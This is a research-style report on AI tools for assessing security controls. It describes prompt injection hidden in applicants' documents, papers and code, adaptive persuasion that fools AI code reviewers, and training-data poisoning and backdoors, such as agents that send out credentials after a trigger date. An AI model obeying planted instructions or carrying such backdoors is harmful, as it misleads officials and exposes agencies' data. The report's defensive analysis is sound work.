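### Relevant text that covers only part of a control

Even with the right passages, a model can miss what they leave out. A policy might require managers to review access periodically without specifying which managers, how often, or for which accounts. Because the text is relevant, a model can easily judge the control fully covered when it is only partly covered. Saha and Shukla found that the stronger models' remaining errors were mostly at the boundaries of partial coverage. The human experts also disagreed most often about whether a control was fully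 or partly covered.

Models seem to be much worse at noticing missing text than at checking text that is present. The clearest measurements come from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and asked AI judges to score each note against a transcript of the consultation. A judge that guessed would score the flawed note lower half the time. Across eight judge designs, judges scored it lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing.

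*AbsenceBench* (2025) found the same weakness in general text, and found that detecting missing text became harder when fewer pieces were missing. One explanation is that a model works by relating pieces of text to one another, and missing text leaves it nothing to relate. If this result holds for security documents, a plan that omits one paragraph is more dangerous than one that omits half its content, because the model is less likely to notice the omission.

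Fox and colleagues tried rewording the instructions and taking votes among judges, but neither detected missing facts well enough to be usable on single notes. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note helped more. Still, the more sensitive of their two methods caught only 36.9 percent of the notes with a missing fact, and it wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of sound notes.

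An agency can similarly break a security control into questions before the model reads any evidence. For account removal, the questions might be which systems have logins, what triggers removal in each, and how long it takes. A blank answer for the reporting database is easier to notice than a sentence missing from 400 pages. NIST's assessment guide already divides controls into separate items to determine, so the agency would not have to write the questions from scratch.

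### Written claims taken as proof of practice

Saha and Shukla measured only whether documents cover a control, as did Negi and colleagues. A tool could score 100 percent on both tests and still mark an access review as satisfied when a policy requires it but nobody carries it out.

There is some evidence that models give written claims more credit than people do. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked five models to score the risk posed by a fictional business partner from 0 to 10. The models included ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. They based their scores on the partner's answers to 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures. Fifty security and IT professionals scored the same answers. The models' average score, over five runs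 each, was 1.94, and the professionals' was 3.60. Senior staff and specialists were more cautious still, at 3.87.

Most of the partner's answers were confident claims. For example, it said it had antimalware software on every endpoint and tested it quarterly. The professionals rated that risk at 3.5 on average, while the models rated it between 0.8 and 2.3. The gap was smaller for some models when the partner admitted a weakness. It said its manually updated inventory covered only about 85 percent of its software. ChatGPT 5 scored this at 5.3 and Gemini at 5.8, close to the professionals' 5.5.

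One plausible explanation is that experienced people discount a supplier's praise of itself, while the models reacted mainly to problems stated in the text. The study cannot show whether this is true, because nobody knows the correct scores for a fictional company. The professionals also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points.

An agent can query a system as well as read documents about it, but it may still fill gaps with assumptions. In *Automating Security Audit Using Large Language Model based Agent*, Chin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a GPT-4 agent run commands on a Windows computer to check password rules. One check was whether a user called Patrick had changed his password in the past 90 days. The agent correctly found the date of the last change, November 17, 2024, but it did not know the current date and did not look it up, although it could run commands. It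 answered that Patrick complied if today was within 90 days of the change.

The paper marks this check as passed, along with the other five in the experiment. But the same reasoning would have produced the same answer after February 15, 2025, when the 90 days were over. Software that reduced the answer to "compliant" would also have dropped the "if". The paper also reports other problems, including commands that the agent could not run, which led to false positives or endless loops. GPT-4 is now an old model and six checks are too few to estimate an error rate, but the case shows how an assumption can enter a finding that appears to come from live data.

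### Outdated rules and rules that make no difference

A model learns about rules from its training data, which stops at some date and contains far more text about old rules than new ones. On its website for the 2026 rules, FedRAMP warns that historical information about the program "is now often wrong" and tells readers to be especially careful with information from language models and AI services. The training data of a model trained before June 2026 could include fifteen years of material about the old program but not the final new rules. The model might describe a class C certification as a Moderate authorization, or advise a provider to start a Rev5 application, which FedRAMP will stop accepting in June 2027.

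The 90-day password rule in the Windows experiment is another example. Many organizations required scheduled password changes for decades, but NIST has advised against them since 2017. It instead recommends that systems reject passwords that are common or known to have leaked. A model that applies the older rule could flag a system that follows NIST's advice. It could also pass one that forces changes every 90 days but accepts predictable passwords such as "Summer2026!". The agency's own policy may still require scheduled changes, so the model needs both the current guidance and the local requirement.

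Giving the model the current text fixes this problem only if the model's finding depends on that text. FedRAMP publishes its rules as raw data with instructions for AI agents, and advises users to point their AI services to that source.

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on the rule it is given. They gave five open models about 4,000 cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, each with a rule, and asked whether the case complied. Then they changed the rule and kept the case the same. The four general-purpose models changed their verdicts 5 to 8 percent of the time when the rule was deleted, 8 to 12 percent when it was replaced with one from another area, and 6 to 14 percent when its obligations were reversed, so that "must" became "must not". These models were right on 90 to 92 percent of the original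 cases, so their accuracy did not reveal how little their verdicts depended on the rule.

In many cases the model could probably reach the right verdict from the facts alone. A story about a company that sold medical records without consent sounds like a violation even without the law beside it. In cases where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, replacing the rule with a different one changed the verdict at least 73 percent of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that models use the rule when it matters. That is partly true, but the test included only cases where deleting the rule had already changed the verdict, so it left out any case where the rule should have affected the verdict and didn't.

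That experiment used older open models, and its standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, which sometimes removed the important clause. Asking the models to quote the relevant part of the rule before answering did not significantly improve accuracy for any model, and it made one slightly worse.

A model that recalls a standard well can still judge controls poorly. Negi and colleagues chose most of their models by how well each had recalled the guidance in ISO 27002 in an earlier test. Phi-4 scored highest on that test, at 83 percent, but its balanced accuracy was only 59.9 percent when it judged real policies. Granite 4.1, which had recalled less of the standard, reached a balanced accuracy of 75 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on conforming and non-conforming controls, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50 percent.

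A simple way to test an assessment tool is to change a requirement on purpose. If the deadline for removing accounts changes from one day to one hour, some of the tool's findings on account removal should change too. If none do, the tool is probably judging by what security documents usually look like.

### The order of the passages

The model may also reach a different finding if it reads the same passages in a different order. The retrieval ranking normally sets this order, and nobody chooses it with the finding in mind. Adding an unrelated document to the collection, or changing the software that ranks passages, can change the order.

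*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models in May 2026, including several of the strongest then available. It presented the material for each question in six different orders and counted a flip if the answer changed at least once. The table gives the flip rates for two kinds of material that resemble what an assessment tool retrieves.

| Model | Short passages reordered | Whole documents reordered |
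|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 13% | 8% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B (small, open-weight) | 72% | 41% |

Some of these flips would have happened even with the order fixed, since a model can give different answers to identical input, partly because of the software that runs it. The study estimated this effect by also running two Gemini models repeatedly with the order fixed. Answers changed substantially more often when the order varied, so order itself had an effect, at least for those models. Stronger models flipped much less, and models released since then may do better still.

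The questions came from general tests that require combining facts from several passages, not from security assessments. A short answer can also vary in more ways than a finding with two possible values, so the rates may be higher than they would be for controls. In the medical diagnosis tests in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), reordering the same clinical evidence changed between 29 and 53 percent of final outcomes, depending on the model.

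An agency can look for this problem by running each control in several orders and having a person review any control whose findings differ. Saha and Shukla paid about $85 in model fees to assess all 1,007 controls once, so six orders would have cost around $500. But agreement among the six runs is weak evidence that the finding is right. If retrieval never selected page 312, all six could produce the same wrong finding, that the agency removes accounts on time.

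### Convincing reasons for wrong findings

A model normally writes a justification for each finding, and an official who sees a clear explanation with a page reference may assume that the finding follows from it. In the contractor example, the model could accurately quote the access chapter and explain that the automatic process meets the one-day limit. Checking the quotation would not expose the mistake, because every sentence would be true of the central login service.

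Sometimes the justification is false as well. The prompts in the ISO 27002 test contained both the requirement and passages from the policy, and Negi and colleagues found that many models confused the two. For example, Gemma 3n reported that a policy covered data masking, which hides sensitive values from people who do not need them, but only the requirement mentioned it. This kind of error is fairly easy to catch because software can search the policy for the quoted words. Clearer labels in the prompt would probably prevent some of these errors.

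Confidence scores were no more useful. In the sample answers that Negi and colleagues examined, some models gave a score of 30 with every "non-conformity" and 90 or 95 with every "conformity". Another model gave 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong. With scores like the first set, an agency that sent only low-confidence findings to a human reviewer would send all the reported problems but none of the passes, which include any gaps the model missed.

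Expert ratings of explanations can also leave out the controls that a tool wrongly passes. Reviewers gave PACE's explanations an average of 4.4 out of 5 at one organization and 4.2 at the other for being grounded in the evidence. But they rated explanations only for controls that the tool had marked as partly covered or not covered. The ratings are encouraging for anyone working through the reported problems, but they don't measure how convincing the explanations were when the tool wrongly passed a control.

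### Why high accuracy can hide missed gaps

Vendors and researchers often summarize all these errors in one accuracy figure. In the 300-control example, suppose a tool better than the earlier one misses 10 percent of the 15 gaps and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 285 working controls. On average, it misses 15 × 0.10 = 1.5 gaps and raises 285 × 0.05 = 14.25 false alarms. Those 15.75 errors give it an accuracy of 94.75 percent, just below the 95 percent of a tool that marks every control "satisfied".

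| Tool | Missed gaps | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of gaps, flags 5% of working controls | 1.5 | 14.25 | 94.75% |
| Always answers "satisfied" | 15 | 0 | 95% |
| Misses 2% of gaps, flags 10% of working controls | 0.3 | 28.5 | 90.4% |

The least accurate tool in the table misses the fewest gaps. Whether it is the best choice depends on how much time the agency has to investigate false alarms and how much harm a missed gap could cause.

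The fifth model that Sadhu and colleagues tested, Llama Guard 3, behaved almost like the tool that always passes. It is a safety filter that they adapted to check regulations, a job its developers never trained it for. It answered "compliant" in more than 98 percent of cases, but was right only 51 percent of the time because about half the cases were violations. If it behaved the same way on the 300 controls, it would score about 94 percent.

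Agreement with human experts has the same weakness. Across the three policy sets in the ISO 27002 test, the auditors found that 169 of 279 controls conformed. A model that always answered "conformity" would therefore agree with them on 60.6 percent of the controls, and on 100 percent in the one set where every control conformed. The Mistral model's agreement was 65.6 percent, five points above that baseline, and its balanced accuracy was 54.6 percent. Negi and colleagues also repeated 98 runs to check whether the models answered consistently, but a model that always answers "conformity" would pass that check.

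A tool can also have high overall accuracy when many of its passes are wrong. PACE's best result was 90.7 percent, at an organization whose policies fully covered only 110 of the 1,007 controls. The published averages imply that the tool marked about 145 controls as fully covered, and that about 40 of those were not. It wrongly passed fewer than 5 percent of the 897 incompletely covered controls, but there were so many of them that these errors made up more than a quarter of its passes. At the second organization, the same calculation gives about 60 wrong passes out of 170.

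The share of passes that are wrong therefore depends on the system as well as the tool. In the 300-control example, the tool with the 10 percent miss rate passes about 272 controls, and 1.5 of those passes are wrong. If half the controls had gaps, the same tool would pass about 157 controls, and 15 of those passes would be wrong. A vendor that tests its tool on well-run systems will report more reliable passes than an agency with a neglected system can expect.

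A language model's risk scores can correlate strongly with experts' scores and still be much lower. In the CIS Controls study, the models' average scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the professionals' scores, which means that the two groups ranked the topics similarly. But if an agency investigated every topic with a score of 3 or more, it would investigate 17 of the 18 topics using the professionals' average scores, and only two to five using the scores of any one model. The agency could lower the threshold for the models, but it would first have to compare their scores with those of its own experts.

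Even separate rates for missed gaps and false alarms give every control equal weight. A missing signature on a training policy and an administrator account without two-factor authentication each count as one gap. A tool that catches nine gaps in ten may therefore be acceptable or dangerous, depending on which one it misses.

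## Instructions hidden in the documents under review

A model can also reach a wrong finding because someone wrote the evidence to mislead it. Prompt injection is text inside the material under review that a model follows as if it were an instruction. An assessment tool sends the model the agency's instructions, the control's wording and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, and nothing enforces a boundary between them. If a security plan contains an instruction to AI assessors on how to rule on account removal, the model may treat it as part of its task.

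Authorizations are vulnerable to hidden instructions because the applicant writes much of the package and benefits from a favorable finding. Even an honest applicant's package can contain hidden instructions, because it includes text written by contractors, software suppliers and strangers.

### Where the text can sit and what it can do

In a security plan, instructions can be written in white on a white page or in type too small to notice. Programmers can put them in code comments, which do not affect how a program runs. They can also go in a file's metadata, such as its title and author fields, which people rarely open but conversion software may pass to the model. Even someone with no connection to the applicant may be able to add instructions to a log by typing them into a login form, because web servers often record what visitors type. An attacker could also plant instructions in the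 reference collections that a tool consults, which is a form of poisoning.

Hidden instructions can cause a model to record a missing control as satisfied, or cause an agent to misuse its permissions. For example, an agent that can send email and open the agency's vulnerability reports might follow an instruction in a log entry to email those reports to an outsider. Changing a finding takes no special permissions, so it can happen even with a tool that can only read documents and fill in a form.

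### Hidden messages to AI peer reviewers

The best-documented real case comes from scientific publishing. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported hidden instructions in 17 draft papers from 14 institutions in eight countries (Crouse, 2025, *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments*). *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers. Ten told an AI reviewer to be positive, three told it to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three dictated the contents of the review, including which trivial weaknesses to list. The true number is probably higher, since authors could remove the text before posting a paper publicly.

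One author defended the hidden instructions as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin points out that a harmless instruction, such as one to review a different paper, would be enough for a trap, whereas these instructions all favored the author.

It is less clear whether the instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test in which the model still listed negatives, and would have rated the paper highly even without the hidden text. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reports acceptance rates of up to 100 percent with simple injections, but many of the models already accepted more than 95 percent of papers. In Lin's informal test, the hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. An assessment tool that asks the model for gaps may therefore be harder to manipulate than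 one that asks for a summary.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers. They counted only papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 before the injection, so that scores that were already generous would not count as successes. An altered font made the instruction look like a copyright notice to people, while software still extracted the hidden words. With Gemini 3 Flash, the instruction raised between 63 and 69 percent of the low-scoring papers to 8 or more, depending on the conference. With GPT-5.4, it raised 1.8 percent. The main test used one instruction for all models, so an author who adapted it to GPT-5.4 might succeed more often.

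In both peer review and control assessment, an interested party supplies the document. But a reviewer's score is partly opinion, whereas a control is usually either in place or not, and other evidence can sometimes show which. Penalties also differ by field. Li and colleagues report that ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, now treats hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct.

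### False assurances to AI code reviewers

Code review is closer to the assessment of technical controls, because a flaw is in the code regardless of the comments. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, gave eight models 100 short programs with one flaw each. Some versions had misleading comments, such as a false record of a security review. The comments changed detection rates by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Thornton suggests that models are harder to mislead when the material itself contains the answer. However, the programs were written for the test, and the comments were not revised when they failed to mislead the models.

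Attackers also try this outside the laboratory. In March 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found a script on its platform with thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a test of similar notices on seven unnamed models, using 100 scripts the company had confirmed as malicious or abusive. Twenty notices cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90 to 67 percent, but the rates of the three strongest models stayed level or rose slightly. When notices made up more than a quarter of a file, the models flagged at least 98 percent of the scripts, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious.

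Cloudflare also reports that average detection fell from 67.3 to 53.3 percent when the notices made up less than 1 percent of a file. This drop probably overstates the effect of the notices, because a few notices make up so little of a file only when the file is large. The models caught fewer than 18 percent of scripts over 3 megabytes even without notices.

A false claim can mislead an AI reviewer even if it contains no instruction. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI reviewers on 1,062 proposed code changes. Each change put a known flaw back into a program and came with a false explanation. The reviewers often caught claims they could check, such as a mention of new tests that were not there, but did worse with claims they could not check. When the explanation mentioned an earlier approval, some of the weaker models rejected fewer than 35 percent of the changes.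 GLM-5, a mid-ranking model, approved some changes that came with this kind of explanation, but rejected more than 80 percent of them when the same code came with other explanations.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted most of the false explanations. All the rejection rates are probably lower than they would be for a random set of flawed changes, because Melo and colleagues kept only changes that had fooled at least one of two small models. The two small models were also among the eight tested, which makes their results look especially bad.

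Security plans often state that a previous assessor accepted a control, or that the platform underneath the application provides it. Inherited controls are common, so a tool cannot treat such a claim as suspicious in itself and has to check whether the platform provides the control.

An applicant who can practice does much better than one with a single try. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested two widely used review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on 33 known flaws put back into copies of real projects. Across 264 attempts, stock persuasive phrases gained only one extra approval, and the tool rejected that change in all five repeats. The researchers then had a model revise its explanations using feedback from a private copy of the reviewer. This won approval for 32 of the 33 changes, at an average cost of less than $2 per attempt.

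Four of those 32 had also passed with a neutral description, so the revised text changed the outcome in 28 of the other 29 cases. The approvals held in 76 percent of repeat reviews by Claude Code and 66 percent of those by CodeRabbit. This result is compatible with Thornton's because Thornton tested fixed comments, while Alexopoulos and colleagues adapted the text.

Vendors applying for government authorization may also be able to practice. They would bring their own AI access keys to the Army's Project Gatekeeper, so they would know which model examines their code and could test wording on it, though they would have to guess the Army's instructions to that model.

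### Compliance records made from suppliers' documents

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports the published test that most closely resembles a control assessment. Five models turned industrial documents into structured records, such as hazard summaries from suppliers' safety sheets and compliance data from vendors' bids. Instructions hidden in the documents succeeded in 57.0 percent of trials, and instructions added to the end of the prompt succeeded in 73.2 percent.

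These averages combine very different results from different models. With both placements combined, the attacks succeeded 84 to 90 percent of the time on three small open-weight models, 56 percent on GPT-4o and 11 percent on a Claude Sonnet model. The success rate also depended on what the planted text was meant to achieve.

| Aim of the planted text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet model |
|---|---|---|
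| Override part of the task | 30% | 0% |
| Break the required format | 46% | 1% |
| Leak information | 40% | 2% |
| Change a value | 100% | 45% |

Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to change a value looks like an ordinary correction, so the model is less likely to reject it. The 45 percent may be somewhat too high, because the study measured success by searching the output for signs of the attack. That search could also count a reply that mentioned the false value only to warn about it. In one such reply, the Claude model reported an instruction to change a price to one cent and used the real price of $11,040.

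The test documents were synthetic, and most of the tasks involved extracting facts rather than judging whether a requirement was met. Nobody seems to have published a test of prompt injection on an actual control assessment, so how often it would succeed there is unknown.

### Why the flaw may never be fully removed

Hidden instructions resemble an older security problem, SQL injection. A visitor types database commands into a web form, and a badly written site passes them to its database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs the text as a command.

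David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no separate mechanism for instructions and data. Defenses can make an attack less likely or less harmful, but he thinks the flaw may never be completely removed. He concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

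In 2026 studies, the stronger models ignored most crude instructions. This reduces the practical concern more than it weakens this argument, because a lower attack success rate is not an enforced boundary. Adapted text still defeated two commercial review tools that year. Those tools used Claude 4.5 models, and none of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may resist better.

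A low success rate gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. An applicant with a copy of the tool could make those attempts in private and submit only the version that worked. That version might still fail in the real assessment, since a model can answer differently each time it runs.

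### Filtering and training

Some filters look for text that people cannot see. Lin recommends extracting the text from a file, running optical character recognition on an image of each page, and comparing the results. This should expose white lettering and altered fonts, but not a visible misleading sentence. Lists of forbidden phrases are even weaker because, as David C warns, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

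Another option is to remove the author's words. When Alexopoulos and colleagues deleted the descriptions, commit messages and code comments, the review tools again caught every flaw that the persuasive text had hidden. But Thornton found that deleting comments made weaker models miss more flaws, because honest comments help them understand the code. Deleting text is even less suitable for controls that depend on policies and procedures, where the applicant's words are much of the evidence.

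Developers also train models to rank the operator's instructions above anything in a document. According to Thornton, one such training method, SecAlign, cut injection success to about zero. However, *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, warns that defenses effective against fixed attacks may fail once an attacker adapts. Some methods are also hard for an agency to adopt. StruQ, which gives instructions and data separate channels, needs a specially trained model and a modified interface. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that these requirements may be impractical for anyone using a commercial model over the internet.

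Ranking instructions correctly would not protect a model from false statements of fact. A model that obeys only the agency can still accept a false claim in a plan that the last assessor tested a control, because it reads the plan to learn such facts.

### Keeping untrusted text away from permissions

A different approach is to limit what a model can do, since planted text may still influence it. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a planning model turns the trusted request into a short program, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted material but cannot change the program's steps.

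In an assessment, the planning model might write a program that opens the access policy, has the quarantined model extract the date of the last access review, compares that date with the deadline and records a finding. Ordinary software would run the program, label each value with its source and permitted readers, and check the agency's rules before every action. A request in the policy to email the vulnerability reports could not add an email step to the program.

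Later work extends this design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies it to groups of agents that pass data to one another, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks on a plan before it runs. *CARI* describes two other systems that each address part of the problem. FIDES labels data as it moves through an agent, and Progent controls what an agent may do with its tools.

The NCSC article recommends a simpler rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A model reading one vendor's security plan could not then open another vendor's vulnerability reports. The rule is easy to apply when a tool handles one package at a time, but harder when an agent must compare reports from many agencies, as the reciprocity agents proposed by CSET would.

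### Why fixed answers still allow a false "satisfied"

An agency can also restrict the quarantined model to fixed answers, such as "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", so that it cannot return a new command or a copied password. But planted text can still change which answer the model gives, and in a control assessment that answer may be the finding itself. *CaMeLoT* notes that, in CaMeL generally, an injection cannot issue instructions to the planning model but can alter a value that the quarantined model returns.

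Watson and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their required format barred extra fields, but false values still passed because the price field can hold a false price as easily as a true one.

Labeling data as untrusted helps only in part. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical account of such systems, shows how a value extracted from untrusted text keeps that label. An agency could use the label to block sensitive actions, but if it rejected every untrusted finding, it would reject every finding based on the applicant's documents. It would be more practical for the agency to use the label to show the authorizing official which findings are supported only by the applicant's own words.

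Deliberate errors can also do more damage than accidental ones. In the 300-control example with 15 gaps, a tool that misses 20 percent of the gaps by accident misses 3. If the applicant plants text aimed at each gap, and it changes 45 percent of the 12 findings that would otherwise have been correct, the tool misses another 5.4 gaps on average, for a total of 8.4. The applicant can also concentrate on the most serious gaps. The official would still receive a list of about 21 problems, 14 of them false alarms, so the assessment would look strict.

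The best protection against a false "satisfied" is evidence that the applicant did not write. Melo and colleagues recommend identifying each claim an author makes and testing it against other evidence. Thornton's most effective defense similarly gave the models the results of ordinary code-scanning software. Detection rose to 96.9 percent, and the models found 47 percent of the flaws they previously missed. For account removal, software could compare the personnel office's list of departures with the accounts still active on every system. Where no such data exists, an assessor would have to interview staff or test the control.

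An agency can also treat attempted injection as evidence about the applicant. For grant funding, where the applicant also writes the document under review, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes including detected attempts in the scoring. But detection is unreliable. In Melo and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly described the submission as manipulative in about a quarter of its reviews, and every other model did so in fewer than 10 percent, so an official should not assume a package is clean because the tool raised no warning.

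## Tampering with models, reference documents and risk scores

Instructions hidden in an applicant's documents affect only the assessments that use those documents. An attacker who tampers with a tool's model, the reference documents it searches or the risk scores it looks up can affect many assessments, including those of honest applicants. The attacker can do this months before an assessment begins, so the applicant's documents may contain nothing suspicious.

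Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out NIST's vocabulary for these attacks.

| What the attacker changes | NIST's term |
|---|---|
| Examples that a model learns from | Data poisoning |
| The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts | Model poisoning |
| Documents that a tool looks up while it runs | Knowledge base poisoning, a form of indirect prompt injection |
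| Inputs to a model that is already trained | Evasion |

Evasion is the closest term for tampering with a risk score, because the attacker changes the data the scoring model receives but not the model itself.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it copied from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to teach the model to follow instructions. Anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of influencing pretraining, but poisoning post-training usually requires access to the developer's data or to the people who write it.

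A backdoor is behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If a few hundred training documents contain the phrase and follow it with the same odd text, training adjusts the model's parameters to predict that text. Because the phrase appears nowhere else, the remaining data does little to undo the link, and the model behaves normally on other text.

In an assessment, the trigger could be a product's name and the behavior could be to mark every control "satisfied". An agency that tested the tool on other vendors' packages might find that it missed 3 of the 15 gaps in the 300-control example, but the tool would miss all 15 on a package that named the product. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance measures usually reveal poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs, but they would not reveal a backdoor like this one.

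### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would have meant far more documents for larger models because they train on more text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models read about 20 tokens per parameter, and among these the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were all of the two smallest sizes and read half or double that amount per parameter.

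The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The researchers measured the backdoor's effect by how much less predictable the model's output became after the trigger, and counted a rise of 50 points as noticeable degradation. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 points at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion in the largest model's training data.

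Gibberish is a fairly harmless behavior to plant, since a user would notice it immediately. The team chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training the model. In smaller experiments, they planted a switch from English to German, and they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples) to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the team did not test whether any pretraining backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

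*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on a single artificial neuron. The trigger strength an attacker needs grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of the data, if the neuron cannot learn new features, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can. When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second. Language models are far more complicated than a single neuron, so this result suggests a mechanism but does not prove that it operates in them.

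The attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. In its own account of the study, Anthropic argued that this was already a bigger obstacle than the number of documents. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined one way to do it, by posting text in the public discussion areas of other people's websites. They built a method for estimating whether such text survives developers' crawling and filtering, and concluded that the approach is feasible.

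### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, investigated the question that the earlier study left open. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The planted behavior was to run one fixed command an attacker had chosen.

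The backdoor survived. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of test prompts, and the smallest model did so on 13.1 percent. With a rare string that an attacker would have to insert, even the largest model did so on only 10.5 percent. These rates probably overstate the danger to an assessment that runs each control once, because one success in 32 tries was enough for a prompt to count. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

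This attack also used far more than 250 documents. From the figures Hu and colleagues give, 0.1 percent is about 500,000. When they cut the number to 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, down from 20 percent in a comparable run. The 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish would therefore not be enough for a more useful backdoor, at least in models of this size. But success rose with model size, and commercial models are much larger than any the team could afford to train.

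An attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model has an easier task. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that behaved normally until the system date reached a chosen year, then secretly sent the user's credentials to an outsider. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests. The agents' replies almost never mentioned it, and standard benchmarks did not reveal it. An agency that tested such a model before the chosen year would have seen nothing wrong.

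Across 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data they used. That threshold isn't universal, though. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors in small add-ons to a model, using no more than 50 poisoned examples on a 7-billion-parameter model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model needed more examples.

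### What this means for security findings

None of these experiments made a model change a finding on a security control. The closest evidence comes from models that score other models' answers. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned these judge models on poisoned examples. When 1 percent of the training data was poisoned with a one-word trigger, the attacker's score tripled. An attacker with full control of the training could raise the score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5, while one who could only plant text on the web could raise it by 20 percent.

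The trigger has to appear in the text that the judge reads. In an authorization, the applicant writes much of that text and could easily include the trigger. The word "satisfied" is also short and fixed, like the outputs that researchers have already planted. These are reasons to take the threat seriously, but nobody seems to have measured how often a poisoned model would mark a missing control as satisfied when the evidence showed that the control was missing.

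The risk depends on how the agency obtained its model. A tool that uses a general commercial model is exposed mainly through the web text in its training data, which was the weakest route in the judge experiments. A tool fine-tuned on an agency's past assessments is more exposed because earlier applicants wrote much of the evidence in those files. Models that summarize code need similar care because a reviewer may rely on the summary to decide whether a change is safe. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports that attacks on these models still succeeded at high rates when less than 0.01 percent of the training data was poisoned.

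### Checking a model's origin and behavior

A provenance record lists where a model and its training data came from, who changed them and when. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers of training data also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The person who downloads the data can then recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. The same check works for a model file. A digital signature also ties the file to a key that only the publisher should hold.

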